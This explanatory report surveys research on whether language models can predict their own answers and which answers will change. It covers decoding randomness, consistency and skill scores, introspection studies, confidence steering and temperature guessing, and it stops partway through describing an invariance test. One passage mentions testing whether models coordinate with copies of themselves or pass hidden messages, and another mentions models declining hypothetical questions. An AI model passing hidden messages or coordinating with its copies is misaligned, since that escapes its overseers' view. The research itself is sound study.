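# Can language models predict which of their own answers will change?

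## What it means for a model to predict its own answer

A large language model is a computer program that continues a piece of text, and it forms the core of chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The same model can give two different answers to the same question. In self-prediction, the model reads a prompt (the text that a user or an application sends it) and predicts what it would answer, or how likely its answer is to change. Researchers then collect its real answers and compare them with the prediction. Self-prediction is useful if it is reliable, because it can identify an unstable answer with one query, while repeating the question takes many.

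### Why the same question gets different answers

A model generates text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. A separate procedure, the decoder, then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats with the longer text.

Most chat systems pick by sampling, that is, by a random draw in which likelier tokens win more often. Temperature controls how much more often. If z is a token's score and T the temperature, the token's probability is exp(z/T) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case in which a customer-support model has four possible next moves in a refund dispute, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0:

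| Next move | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Escalate case | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask for details | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny request | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

The scores are the same in every column, and only the decoder's setting differs. The model looks up the order almost nine times in ten under one setting and less than half the time under another. Each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next, so one different draw early on can change the rest of the text. A model that writes a long chain of reasoning makes many such draws before it answers.

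The randomness comes from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm whose output only looks random. Hydari and Iqbal point out that fixing the generator's state, the model, the prompt and the hardware conditions produces the same text again. So the draw depends on a number that is outside the network and normally not in the prompt, which affects what a model could predict.

A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, where the decoder takes the top-scoring token every time (greedy decoding) instead of drawing one at random. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reports a test in which one of Alibaba's open Qwen models was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000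 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

The cause is that computers round when they add numbers of different sizes, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so a user's answer can depend on how many other people are using it. When the researchers swapped in routines that keep the order fixed whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts came out identical. In a separate speed test, the fixed-order version took 42 seconds for work that the ordinary software did in 26.

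Such rounding errors are tiny and change a greedy choice only where two tokens nearly tie, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured their effect on token probabilities across several models and types of chip. The effect was negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and significant for those between about 0.2 and 0.8. Numerical noise therefore most affects the choices that sampling already makes unstable.

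A self-prediction can also fail because the provider has replaced the model without changing its name or telling anyone. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) lists such replacements among the sources of variation. If a prediction made in March is checked in June, the June answers may come from a different model.

### Three ways of asking again

Results about "asking again" come from three rather different experiments, and it is easy to misapply a conclusion from one to another.

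The simplest way to repeat a question is to enter the identical prompt in a fresh session, a new conversation with the same model that contains nothing from earlier ones. Besides the user's question, the text that reaches a model can include hidden instructions, the conversation so far, saved memories, retrieved documents and the output of tools. If an application inserts a memory of yesterday's chat, the model receives a different prompt even though the user typed the same words. A fresh session with memory switched off removes earlier conversations and saved memories. The answer can still change because of sampling, numerical noise or an unannounced model update, which is why Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, recommends that researchers record the model version, date and temperature of every query.

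The separation matters especially for self-prediction. If a model writes "my answer would be B" and the real question follows in the same conversation, it may answer B only because its prediction is in the context.

Another experiment changes the prompt, either by rewording it without changing its meaning or by adding or removing something. Psychologists have long distinguished repeating a test from rewording it. Giving people the same test twice measures test-retest reliability, and giving them two equivalent versions measures parallel-forms reliability. Lin applies both ideas to language models and cites work in which moral judgments shifted dramatically after trivial formatting changes, such as "(A)" in place of "Case 1". A model could give the same answer whenever a prompt is repeated but change it when the prompt is reworded. If an edit adds real information, a changed answer isn't necessarily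 a fault.

A user can also challenge an answer within one conversation by asking "are you sure?", which prompts the model to answer again. The prompt for the second answer contains the first answer and the user's doubt. The model may change its answer because the user questioned it, or repeat its answer because the first one is in the prompt. The second answer is therefore not independent of the first, and it is weak evidence about what the model would answer in a fresh session.

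Herbold and Lemmerich (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation*, make this a general rule. They divide the process into writing the prompt, generating the text and interpreting the text, each with its own uncertainty, and insist that a study state which parts it holds fixed and which it varies. They include interpretation because someone has to decide when two answers count as the same. "Edinburgh" and "Edinborough" are different strings but the same answer to a question about Scotland's capital. Multiple-choice questions mostly avoid this problem because the answer is one letter, which is presumably part of why researchers use them so much.

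### From answer shares to a rate of change

Suppose a model receives one prompt many times in fresh sessions, and 70% of its answers are A, 20% are B and 10% are C. These shares are its answer distribution for that prompt. Consistency is the probability that two independent answers agree, and it follows directly from the shares. The chance that both answers are A is 0.7 × 0.7, because neither draw affects the other. The same goes for B and C, and the three cases cannot overlap, so their chances add:

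0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54

Two answers agree 54% of the time and differ the other 46%. In general, consistency is the sum of the squared answer shares. It equals 1 when the model always gives the same answer and 1/k when k answers are equally common.

The 46% chance that two answers differ often seems surprisingly high for a model that clearly favours one answer, partly because people confuse it with the 30% chance that a single answer differs from the favourite. *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs* (2025) proposes the second quantity, one minus the largest share, as the measure of inconsistency for questions with several possible answers. The pairwise figure is never smaller, because either of the two answers may be the one that differs from the favourite.

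In the Feynman experiment, consistency depended heavily on what counted as the same answer. When the full texts had to match, it was below 8%, because the sum of squared shares cannot exceed the largest share, which was 78 in 1,000. When only the wording of the birthplace had to match, it was 0.992² + 0.008², or 98.4%. The two wordings did not conflict geographically, because Queens is part of New York City.

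Temperature matters as much. For the refund table, the formula gives a consistency of 0.76 at temperature 0.5, 0.47 at 1 and 0.32 at 2. For Herbold and Lemmerich, changing the temperature in effect means using a different language model. An ordinary prompt doesn't mention the temperature, so a model has to predict its own consistency partly by guessing the temperature.

A flip is a change in the model's most common answer, either between two prompts or between two rounds of asking. In the example, two single answers differ 46% of the time, but the most common answer remains A as long as the distribution doesn't change. In five draws from that distribution, A is the sole leader only about 84% of the time, and otherwise another answer ties with it or beats it. Some of the flips that researchers record with five samples per prompt will therefore be sampling noise.

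If a model has exact information about its own answer shares, and these are 0.7 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.1 for a third answer, it can forecast a 70% chance that its next answer will be A and a 46% chance that two fresh answers will differ. It cannot predict which draws will come out B, because that depends on the random number generator. If it must give a yes-or-no verdict on whether two fresh answers will differ, its best policy is to answer "no" every time, which will be right 54% of the time, and no further introspection would improve that accuracy.

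Showing the model one of the two answers improves its predictions. The next answer differs 30% of the time after an A, 80% after a B and 90% after a C. A model that sees its earlier answer and predicts a change only after a B or C is right 74% of the time. Prediction is therefore easier in experiments that reveal the earlier answer than in those that hide it, so comparing their raw results would be misleading.

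### Scoring the forecasts

For yes-or-no predictions, the obvious measure is accuracy, the share of predictions that come true. For stated probabilities, which the model writes out in words or digits, researchers mostly use squared error. Let r be the stated probability of a change, and let o be 1 if the answer changed and 0 if it did not. The average of (r − o)² over many predictions is the Brier score, and lower is better. If the true rate of change is q, the expected score is (r − q)² + q(1 − q), so a forecaster does best by stating the true rate but still has an expected score of q(1 − q). When q is 46%, a model that states the true rate scores about 0.25 on average, while a model that is certain of no change scores 0.46.

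Scoring predictions against a measured rate instead of single outcomes removes most of the error floor. For their benchmark of self-prediction tasks in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) sample the model repeatedly, compute the observed rate g, and score the predicted rate r as 1 − (r − g)², so a perfect match earns the maximum score of 1. The observed rate still has sampling error. When it is the share of five answers with some yes-or-no feature, a fifth of the floor remains.

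A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Of all the answers to which it gave a 30% chance of changing, about 30% should change. Calibration is useful but limited. If half the answers in a set have a 5% rate of change and the other half have a 45% rate, a model that predicts 25% for every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its predictions don't help someone who wants to know which answers to distrust.

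Accuracy has a similar flaw, as Zeng and colleagues illustrate. If a model's answer flips on only 5% of the questions, the model can score 0.95 by predicting "no change" every time. Their remedy is the skill score, which is the model's score minus the score of a simple rule that uses only the overall rates. For yes-or-no tasks the rule always gives the more common outcome, and for probabilities it always gives the average. The model with 0.95 has a skill of zero, since the rule also scores 0.95. A second model, whose answers flip on half the questions, might get only 0.70 right. The rule would score 0.50, so that model has a skill of 0.20 and can tell some of the answers that will flip from those that won't. Negative skill means that the model would have scored better by ignoring the question and following the rule.

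Skill scores can in theory run from −1 to 1, but no model can beat the rule by more than the rule's error rate. In the 5% case, even perfect predictions would score only 0.05. A low skill score may therefore mean that the model predicts its own answers badly, or that it rarely changes them and there was little to predict.

### Being right, repeating an answer, and foreseeing it

The phrase "the model knows what it will answer" can mean that the model knows whether its answer will be correct, whether it will give the same answer again, or what the answer will be. Zeng and colleagues test these with separate tasks, which is sensible because a model can have one kind of knowledge without having all three. A model that knows the full distribution of its answers can work out how consistent they are, but it can't work out the distribution from the consistency. For example, before computing the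 result of an easy sum, a model could recognise the sum as one it always answers the same way. Knowing the distribution or the consistency also doesn't establish whether the answer is true.

One of their transcripts shows the difference between predicting that an answer will be correct and predicting that it will be repeated. The question comes from BBQ, a test of social bias. A straight man and a gay man walk into a clothing store. The straight man spends a long time trying things on, while the gay man stands and watches. The model is asked who was disinterested in fashion. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 chose "not enough information" in all five samples. The answer key gives "the gay man", so all five answers were wrong by the key, though a reader might think the model's caution defensible. In a separate query, the researchers showed the model the key's answer and asked how likely its own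 answer was to match. It wrote 0.6, although its stated reasoning mentioned a possible leaning towards the option it kept choosing. That was a poor forecast of correctness. The same model might have done well at predicting whether it would repeat itself, but it wasn't asked that in this transcript. Five identical answers also don't prove complete stability, since a model that gives an answer 87% of the time will give it five times in a row about half the time.

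Consistency is easily confused with correctness because many methods for detecting errors use one as a stand-in for the other. They ask a question several times and treat answers that vary as less reliable. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this approach as useful but notes that it can fail when a model keeps repeating the same wrong answer. *Can multiple-choice questions really be useful in detecting the abilities of LLMs?* (2024) put each question to several models five times and found no direct relationship between consistency and accuracy. It tested older models on one kind of material, and it attributes the result to the particular knowledge the test required. The link is probably stronger elsewhere, but it is empirical and can fail, so a model's ability to forecast its consistency doesn't show that it knows when it is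 right.

A good skill score does not show where the skill comes from. Zeng and colleagues count a self-prediction as a success whenever it matches the model's behaviour, whether the model relied on some access to its own workings, hints in the question, or background knowledge about language models. A stricter test is whether the model has an own-model advantage, meaning that it predicts its own answers better than a different model does from the same information.

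Researchers interpret the evidence in three ways. Some think models have inside knowledge of their own tendencies, which lets them predict their answers better than any outside observer with the same information could. Others think a model predicts its answers as an outsider would, from the question's surface features and what it has learned about models in general. A third group thinks there is often no settled answer to know, because the model's answer changes with the wording, the setting and random sampling.

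## The view that models have inside knowledge of how they will answer

When a model predicts its own answer, the same network makes the prediction and gives the answer. If the model tends to continue the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji" with "Togo", that tendency is already in its weights (the numbers set by training) when someone asks how it would continue the list. A different model has to work out the tendency from examples.

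The argument in its present form comes from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), which starts with an example of human introspection. Alice sits in class thinking about her unwell grandmother, and she is aware of this in a way that nobody watching her can be. The paper makes a narrower claim about models. It says a model knows a fact about itself by introspection if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given the first model's training data and the same question, does not. "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI" would probably fail this test, because a model can learn that from its training data. "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication" could pass if the training data had no record of the model getting such problems wrong.

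### One model predicts itself, and another predicts it

In each hypothetical question, the model reads "Suppose you were asked the following", then a prompt such as the list of countries, and then a question about its answer, for example what the second character would be. If its real answer is "Togo", the correct prediction is "o". The researchers ask for a property of the answer because a model could give the answer itself by ignoring the words "suppose you were asked" and responding to the prompt. Other properties include the first word, whether a number is odd or even, whether a multiple-choice answer falls within a given pair of options, and whether a business decision favours wealth. The model must reply without written reasoning. The real answer comes from a separate session at temperature zero, so the main test concerns the model's top answer and doesn't involve random sampling.

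Without extra training, the models did badly. OpenAI's GPT-4o predicted 32.6% of the properties correctly, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B 26.4% and OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 16.3%. They would have scored roughly the same by giving the most common reply to each type of question. The scores were low partly because untrained models declined about half of the hypothetical questions, and the researchers counted each refusal as an error. But most of the models' predictions also matched their own behaviour hardly better than they matched the behaviour of other models, which counts against the view that self-knowledge is built in.

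The researchers then fine-tuned each model, training it further on about 30,000 hypothetical questions paired with the correct property of its own real answer. The training questions came from six datasets and the test questions from six others. For example, a model might learn to predict the second character of its Wikipedia completions and then be tested on questions about the next animal in a list. On the test datasets, accuracy rose to 49.4% for GPT-4o, 48.5% for Llama and 37.3% for GPT-3.5.

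The gain alone doesn't establish inside knowledge, since 30,000 examples of a model's behaviour could teach any reader a good deal about that model. So the researchers also trained GPT-4o on Llama's examples and Llama on GPT-4o's:

| Model making the prediction | Accuracy on GPT-4o's answers | Accuracy on Llama 70B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 31.8% |
| Llama 70B | 36.6% | 48.5% |

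GPT-4o is more capable than Llama overall, yet it predicted Llama almost 17 points worse than Llama predicted itself. If general ability explained the scores, GPT-4o should have been better at predicting both models. Instead, each model predicted itself better than the other did, even though both had trained on the same number and mix of examples. Binder and colleagues infer from this own-model advantage that a model predicting itself draws on something the examples don't contain. GPT-4 also had the advantage. GPT-3.5's was only 0.8 points, which the researchers attribute to its weaker general abilities.

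They suggest a mechanism they call self-simulation. Given "Near the summits of Mount", a model might compute "Fuji" in its earlier layers and then pick out the second letter, "u", in later ones, without ever writing "Fuji". Another model can carry out the same two steps but may compute a different mountain name. This is speculation, since they studied only the models' behaviour, not their internal workings.

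### Predictions that follow a change in behaviour

A model that had only memorised a description of itself would keep giving that description after its behaviour changed. To test for this, the researchers took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and trained it again on 1,000 answers that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had given to ordinary prompts. This second round included no hypothetical questions. It also changed how the model answered many other prompts, though not always towards Claude's answers.

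On prompts where the answer had changed, the model's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, although it had not been trained to predict the new behaviour. The result held when the researchers adjusted for the possibility that training had made the model's answers less varied. Results were similar for GPT-4 but weak for GPT-3.5.

This is good evidence against a memorised self-description. It is weaker evidence that an outsider couldn't have done the same. The researchers argue that another model trained on Claude's 1,000 answers would be unlikely to change in the same way on new prompts, which seems plausible, but they did not run that comparison. The models also lost their ability to predict themselves after a larger second round of training, so a provider could accidentally remove the skill by updating a model.

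The calibration result comes closest to the question of which answers will change. Suppose a model that has to name an animal answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. The second character of its answer is then "a" 70% of the time and "e" 30%. If the model is well calibrated and is asked many times to predict that character, it will predict "a" 70% of the time. The researchers drew 20 answers and 20 predictions for each of 1,000 prompts at temperature 1 and measured the average gap between the two sets of frequencies. When Llama predicted the second character in the animal task, training on its own behaviour cut the gap from 23.0 percentage points to 8.7. Models trained on another model's behaviour had a gap of 21.3 points, only slightly smaller than with no training.

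The predictions were distributed roughly like the model's actual answers, down to the second and third most common ones. This is surprising because the training examples recorded only the top answer to each prompt, not how often the model would give other answers. GPT-4o showed this effect across several properties, but Llama had no clear advantage when predicting its ethical stance or whether its answer would be among given options.

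This experiment doesn't test whether a model can state the odds of an answer after seeing the prompt once. The model never wrote "70%", but its predictions varied from one query to the next in about the same proportions as its answers. Self-simulation would produce this pattern, because a simulated answer is as random as a real one. A single prediction therefore doesn't reveal how unstable the answer is. A user would have to collect many predictions to find out, and could just as well collect many answers.

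### Where the advantage runs out

The researchers report that models did no better than always guessing the most common outcome when asked to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of the main character in a story, or the length of a response. GPT-4o had trouble predicting even the third word of its output. These properties depend on a sequence of tokens, but the model has to predict them in a single step. If self-simulation is the mechanism, it should fail on long answers. That is a serious limit for current systems, many of which write pages of reasoning before they answer.

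Training also did little for other kinds of self-knowledge. On the Situational Awareness Dataset, which tests what a model knows about itself and its circumstances, GPT-4o scored 0.47 before training and 0.48 after. Its score on one task rose from 0.26 to 0.41, but that task closely resembles the training because it asks a model to predict its own tokens. The researchers saw no clear gains in coordinating with copies of the same model or in passing hidden messages.

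For this report's question, the most damaging failure is in predicting when answers will change. The researchers trained models to predict whether they would switch their answer after the user asked "Are you sure?". Llama predicted itself correctly 74.5% of the time, well above the 50% it would have scored by always predicting the more common outcome. But GPT-4o, trained on the same task, predicted Llama correctly 76.5% of the time, so Llama showed no advantage in predicting itself. Models also showed no advantage in predicting whether an opinion in the prompt would sway their own answers.

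One possible reason is that the features that make an answer likely to change, such as an obscure topic or two close options, are visible in the question. Inside knowledge would then help most with arbitrary details that differ between models, such as the second character of a model's favourite country, and least when any competent reader could tell from the question that the answer might change. This explanation fits both sets of results, but the experiments don't settle whether it is right.

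### Could the other model simply have learned less?

The argument depends on the rival model having had a fair chance. The researchers compared models in both directions, and they trained the rival on Llama's behaviour after Llama's own fine-tuning, which is the behaviour they later tested. They also varied the number of training examples from 1,000 to 30,000. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. That is a little higher than the 31.8% in the main comparison, so the gap is perhaps 13 points instead of 17. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting GPT-4 levelled off at about 36.2%, while GPT-4 predicted itself with 49.6% accuracy. More examples of the same kind would probably not have closed either gap.

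But the examples were not very helpful, because each one gave the rival model only a property of Llama's answer, such as the letter "o", and not the answer itself. Llama already produces "Togo" and only has to learn which part of the word to report, whereas the rival has to work out from single letters and yes-or-no replies which countries, animals and phrases Llama tends to produce. The rival might have done much better with Llama's full answers or the data Meta used to train Llama. The researchers' own definition calls for the rival to have that data, but they assume that examples of behaviour are a rough substitute. A smaller concern is that the prompts addressed the rival as "you" while training it to predict Llama, though the researchers doubt that this mattered after tens of thousands of examples.

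The 2025 conference version of *Looking Inward* is more careful here. A footnote says that a rival's failure to predict a fact is informative but doesn't prove that the fact can't be derived from the data. That seems right, since the experiment shows only that a model had information about itself that a capable outsider did not extract from 30,000 clues.

A different design avoids the problem of unequal learning. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model explains its own behaviour, and other models that see only its inputs and outputs explain it too. Further models then use each explanation to predict what the first model will do. The model's own explanations were more useful for prediction than the outsiders' in every model family tested, even when the outsider was the stronger model. Some of the advantage may come from the reasoning that a model writes out before answering,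 which outsiders did not see, but Google's Gemma 3 models don't write such reasoning and had the advantage too. The result supports the view indirectly, because it concerns explanations that help others predict a model's behaviour and doesn't repeat the original test.

Two other papers provide evidence against this view. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeated the comparison of self-trained and rival models on two small open models and found that models had no advantage in predicting their own answers. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), an outside model given a record of a model's past behaviour predicted that model better than the model predicted itself.

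### A confidence signal that affects behaviour

If a model has inside knowledge about its answers, some internal state should represent it. The best evidence for such a state comes from a Google DeepMind paper, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026), which studied when models decline to answer.

Researchers had GPT-4o answer 1,000 factual questions with four options each. They measured its confidence as the probability it gave to its chosen option, rescaled to match its accuracy on a separate set of questions. They then asked the same questions again, adding a fifth option for abstaining when no answer was clearly correct and a warning that it was better to be safe than sorry. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its confidence in the first round, when it couldn't abstain, strongly predicted which ones. This effect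 was about ten times as large as that of the question's general difficulty, its topic and phrasing, or how easily relevant text could be found on Wikipedia. At about 77% confidence, GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer.

A correlation like this could arise even if the confidence signal had no effect, so the researchers changed the signal directly. They used Gemma 3 27B, whose internal activations (the numbers a network computes while producing its output) are open to inspection. They averaged the activations from 25 correctly answered questions on which the model was confident and subtracted the average from 25 correctly answered questions on which it was not. They then added the difference to the activations while the model worked on new questions, a technique called activation steering. Without steering, Gemma abstained 28.2% of the time. The strongest steering towards high confidence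 cut that to 7.0%, and the strongest steering towards low confidence raised it to 66.5%. Accuracy on the questions it did answer changed much less, from 59.2% under low-confidence steering to 53.7% under high-confidence steering.

The researchers estimate that 67.1% of the steering effect came from a shift of confidence between abstaining and the real answers, and 26.2% from a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision. The first figure deserves some caution because Gemma always picked the option with the highest probability, so moving probability away from "abstain" is nearly the same thing as not abstaining. The researchers also derived the steering direction from questions sorted by how far the best answer led the abstain option. The experiment shows that something inside the model controls abstention and that researchers can turn it up or down. It is less clear that this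 is confidence in the ordinary sense, though the first-round measurements, taken before there was an abstain option, make that reading more plausible.

In a separate query, Kumaran and colleagues showed each of four models the question and its own earlier answer, and asked it to rate its confidence on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings were worse than the token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. But in all four models they improved predictions of when the model would abstain, even after the researchers controlled for the probabilities, so the ratings contained some information about the model's later behaviour that the probabilities lacked. The researchers also found that Gemma's activations just before it answered could account for much of the variation in both measures, and they think each measure partly reflects a richer internal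 state.

This gives some support to the view that models have inside knowledge, but it doesn't establish it. The models rated whether an answer was correct, and the researchers used statistics to turn those ratings into forecasts of behaviour. No outside model rated the same answers, so the study didn't test whether a model has an advantage in rating its own. The internal state also contained no special knowledge of the truth, since it separated correct from incorrect answers only modestly, scoring 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

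GPT-4o's abstentions in the study give a hint about which of its answers were less stable. When the abstain option and the warning were added, its original choice still ranked highest among the four real answers on 82.0% of the questions. Its probabilities for those four answers changed less on questions it went on to answer than on those where it abstained. The researchers didn't test whether a model can say which of its answers are less stable before the prompt changes, though that would be worth finding out.

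### Self-modelling without self-observation

A model could predict its own behaviour better than other models can without observing itself. Lindsey (2026) takes this intermediate position in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study from Anthropic. Lindsey accepts that models are better at modelling themselves than other models are, and attributes this to each model's privileged access to its own learned abstractions, but denies that such results show that the model is explicitly aware of its own processing.

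Suppose one model has learned to sort animals mainly by where they live and another mainly by size, and both have to predict how the first would continue the list "sheep, lion, cow". The first model's prediction will be right because it groups the animals by habitat both when it continues the list and when it predicts how it would. It can do this without representing the fact that it groups animals by habitat. The second model, however capable, starts from the wrong grouping and has to learn the first model's.

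Lindsey would call this self-modelling and keep the word "introspection" for a model's access to its own internal states. A report counts as introspective awareness only if it is accurate and causally depends on the state it describes. The model must also have registered the state internally before putting it into words, and must not have inferred it from its own output. By these criteria, Binder and colleagues' definition is too weak because it includes what a model infers from text it has already written, which any other reader could infer too.

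Lindsey's main experiment illustrates what the stricter standard requires. The researchers insert a pattern of activations that represents a concept, such as "dust", and ask the model whether it notices an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the pattern and named the concept correctly about 20% of the time, and it gave no false positives in 100 trials without an injection. The model's answer depends on a state that is present at that moment and that the researchers control, which is not true of a correct prediction of "o" for "Togo".

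Forecasts about a fresh session depend on self-modelling, even if introspection in Lindsey's sense is real. The internal states that will produce tomorrow's answer don't exist yet, so a model can't observe them. Today's session and tomorrow's share the weights, along with the concepts and habits stored in them. Lindsey found that models sometimes use their earlier activations to judge whether they had meant to say a word that the experimenters had inserted in their responses, but those activations belong to the same conversation.

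Lindsey's reading can also be tested. If the advantage comes from shared concepts, a similar model should have some of it, because models with similar training will have learned similar concepts. Lindsey cites work by Song and colleagues that reports this pattern. Models predicted other models better the more alike they were, and being the same model added nothing beyond that similarity. A model would then be its own best predictor only because no other model is as similar to it, and a sufficiently similar model could predict its answers about as well.

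## The view that models predict themselves as an outsider would

A model can often predict its own answers from information that a well-read outsider would also have. Every capable model answers that the capital of France is Paris, so a model that has learned this can predict its own answer and be fairly confident that it won't change. Anyone can see that a model asked where a minor 17th-century poet was born will probably have to guess, and that its guesses will vary. Models are also trained on a lot of text about chatbots. If a model has learned that chatbots tend to avoid taking sides on political questions, it can predict that it will do the same.

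There is also some reason to doubt that training gives models more than an outsider's view of themselves. Developers first train a language model to predict text that people and other programs wrote, and according to *skepticism about introspection in llms*, a post on the forum LessWrong, it is hard to see how introspection would help with that. One commenter calls this an oversimplification, because the internet contains many examples of people introspecting, but adds that imitating them trains a model to act out introspection rather than to introspect. Later training, in which developers reward a model for the results of its own attempts, might favour self-knowledge more, so I wouldn't put much weight on this argument alone.

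Binder and colleagues found that, after fine-tuning, models predicted their own behavior better than other models did. If models predict themselves as an outsider would, this advantage needs an explanation other than introspection, and the obvious candidate is that a model is more similar to itself than to any other model.

### Do stated judgements track a model's own probabilities?

The result that Lindsey cites comes from Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), who tried in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* to separate inside knowledge from similarity. They gave 21 open models, ranging from 1.5 billion to 405 billion weights, pairs of sentences that differ in one feature, so that only one is grammatical, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". They then measured each model's preference in two ways.

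The direct measure compares the probabilities that the model assigns to two sentences, S₁ and S₂. The preference is log P(S₁) − log P(S₂), which is positive when the model is more likely to produce S₁. For the other measure, the researchers asked the model a question such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" and compared the probabilities of the replies "1" and "2". When a prompt showed both sentences, they tried both orders and averaged the results, so that a habit of choosing the first option would cancel out. They used eight wordings in all and gave the models no extra training in predicting themselves.

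If a model has privileged access to its own probabilities, its stated judgements should follow them more closely than they follow another model's. Similarity alone would produce some of that effect, so the researchers compared every model with every other and estimated how much of the match could be explained by similarity. They included versions of the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo model that differ only in the random numbers from which training started. A model with privileged access should track its own probabilities better than such a near-twin does.

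The researchers found no such advantage. All of the models chose the grammatical sentence more often than chance under both methods, so they could evidently interpret the question. But on the 294 pairs where the models disagreed enough to be informative, the correlation between stated judgements and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even when both came from the same model. At 0.25, one measure accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. A model's judgements matched the probabilities of its twin, or of a relative from the same family, about as well as they matched its own. The match with unrelated models was only 0.03 lower. Once the researchers accounted for how similar the models were, a model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched another model's.

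They repeated the test with word prediction, where a model chooses the better of two continuations. They also included grammatical but meaningless sentences and strings of random words. These have no right answer, so two models can't agree merely because both are correct, and any private preference should be easier to see. The result was the same on all four sets of 1,000 items. Ability did seem to matter, since larger models' stated judgements tended to match larger models' probabilities better.

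This is the best evidence for the outsider view, because no other study here controls for similarity so carefully. But the models had to say which sentence was better English, not which one they were more likely to write. Linguists treat such judgements as introspective when people make them, yet a model could reasonably judge a sentence correct and still be unlikely to write it. The twins were also fairly small models, with 7 or 13 billion weights. Song and colleagues acknowledge that they might have found introspection in a different setting, such as with larger commercial models.

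### Guessing the temperature

The second study began as a dispute about definitions. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) proposed a "lightweight" definition, under which a model introspects if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the description. Their example was a model that wrote a short sentence about elephants and then used the sentence to judge, apparently correctly, whether its sampling temperature was high or low.

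Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this counts too much as introspection. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can now correctly report a fever, and the fever caused the report, but nobody would call it introspection. They propose that a process is introspection only if it is more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. A model that writes a sentence and infers its own sampling temperature from it fails this test, because anyone else could prompt the model and make the same inference.

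To find out what the models were relying on, the researchers asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two of Google's Gemini models to write a sentence and then say whether their temperature was high or low. They varied the real temperature from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1. They asked for a factual sentence, a crazy sentence or a sentence of no specified kind, and the subject was elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game World of Warcraft). All four models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after writing a factual sentence. Three of them also reported a high temperature more often for the fictional creatures than for elephants. The guesses followed the style and subject of the text much more than the actual temperature.

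The researchers then took the sentences written at temperatures of 0.5 or below and 1.5 or above, and compared three ways of guessing whether the temperature was low or high. The model that wrote the sentence guessed immediately afterwards, the same model guessed in a separate query that included the request and the sentence, or a different model guessed from the same information. None of these was more accurate than random guessing, which would be right about half the time with equal numbers of low and high temperatures. The model that had just written the sentence did no better than other models, and in separate queries a model did no better on its own sentences than on another model's.

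This is a hard case for testing whether models have inside knowledge in general. Temperature is set in the decoder, not the network, so the model can infer it only from the words already sampled. The self-reports were probably also at a disadvantage because they came from models running at the temperature in question, sometimes as high as 2, while the separate judgements came from models running at 0.

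The result matters more for forecasts of consistency, which depend heavily on the temperature. A model that infers a high temperature from an odd topic will wrongly predict unstable answers to odd questions when the application has set the temperature to zero.

### Why a correct report doesn't reveal its source

Even if a model's self-predictions were accurate, it would be unclear how the model arrived at them. *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models* (2026), an anonymous submission to a workshop on philosophy and machine learning, argues this formally. It distinguishes a grounded report, which depends on the model's hidden state, from a prompt-bound report, which depends only on the prompt.

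A second system could imitate a model whose reports are grounded by using a record of how often the model gives each possible report for each possible prompt, and picking reports at random in those proportions. It would do this without using a hidden state, yet its reports would have the same frequencies as the model's for every prompt, so no accuracy score could distinguish the two. They would differ only if someone changed the hidden state without changing the prompt, because the grounded report should then change and the other should not. A complete record is unrealistic, but a model that has learned how chatbots usually answer has a rough version of one.

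The proposed remedy is an invariance test. The researchers used activation steering to push three open models towards joy, anger, fear or calm, and recorded their answers to 20 questions. They then asked each model, without steering, how it would answer if steered towards a named emotion, such as joy. Some prompts included sample answers from steering towards a different emotion, such as anger. The question is still about joy, so a prediction based on how joy steering affects the model shouldn't shift towards the anger answers.

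To score this, they counted the content words a report shared with the anger answer and subtracted the number it shared with the joy answer. A positive score means the report is closer to the wrong answer.

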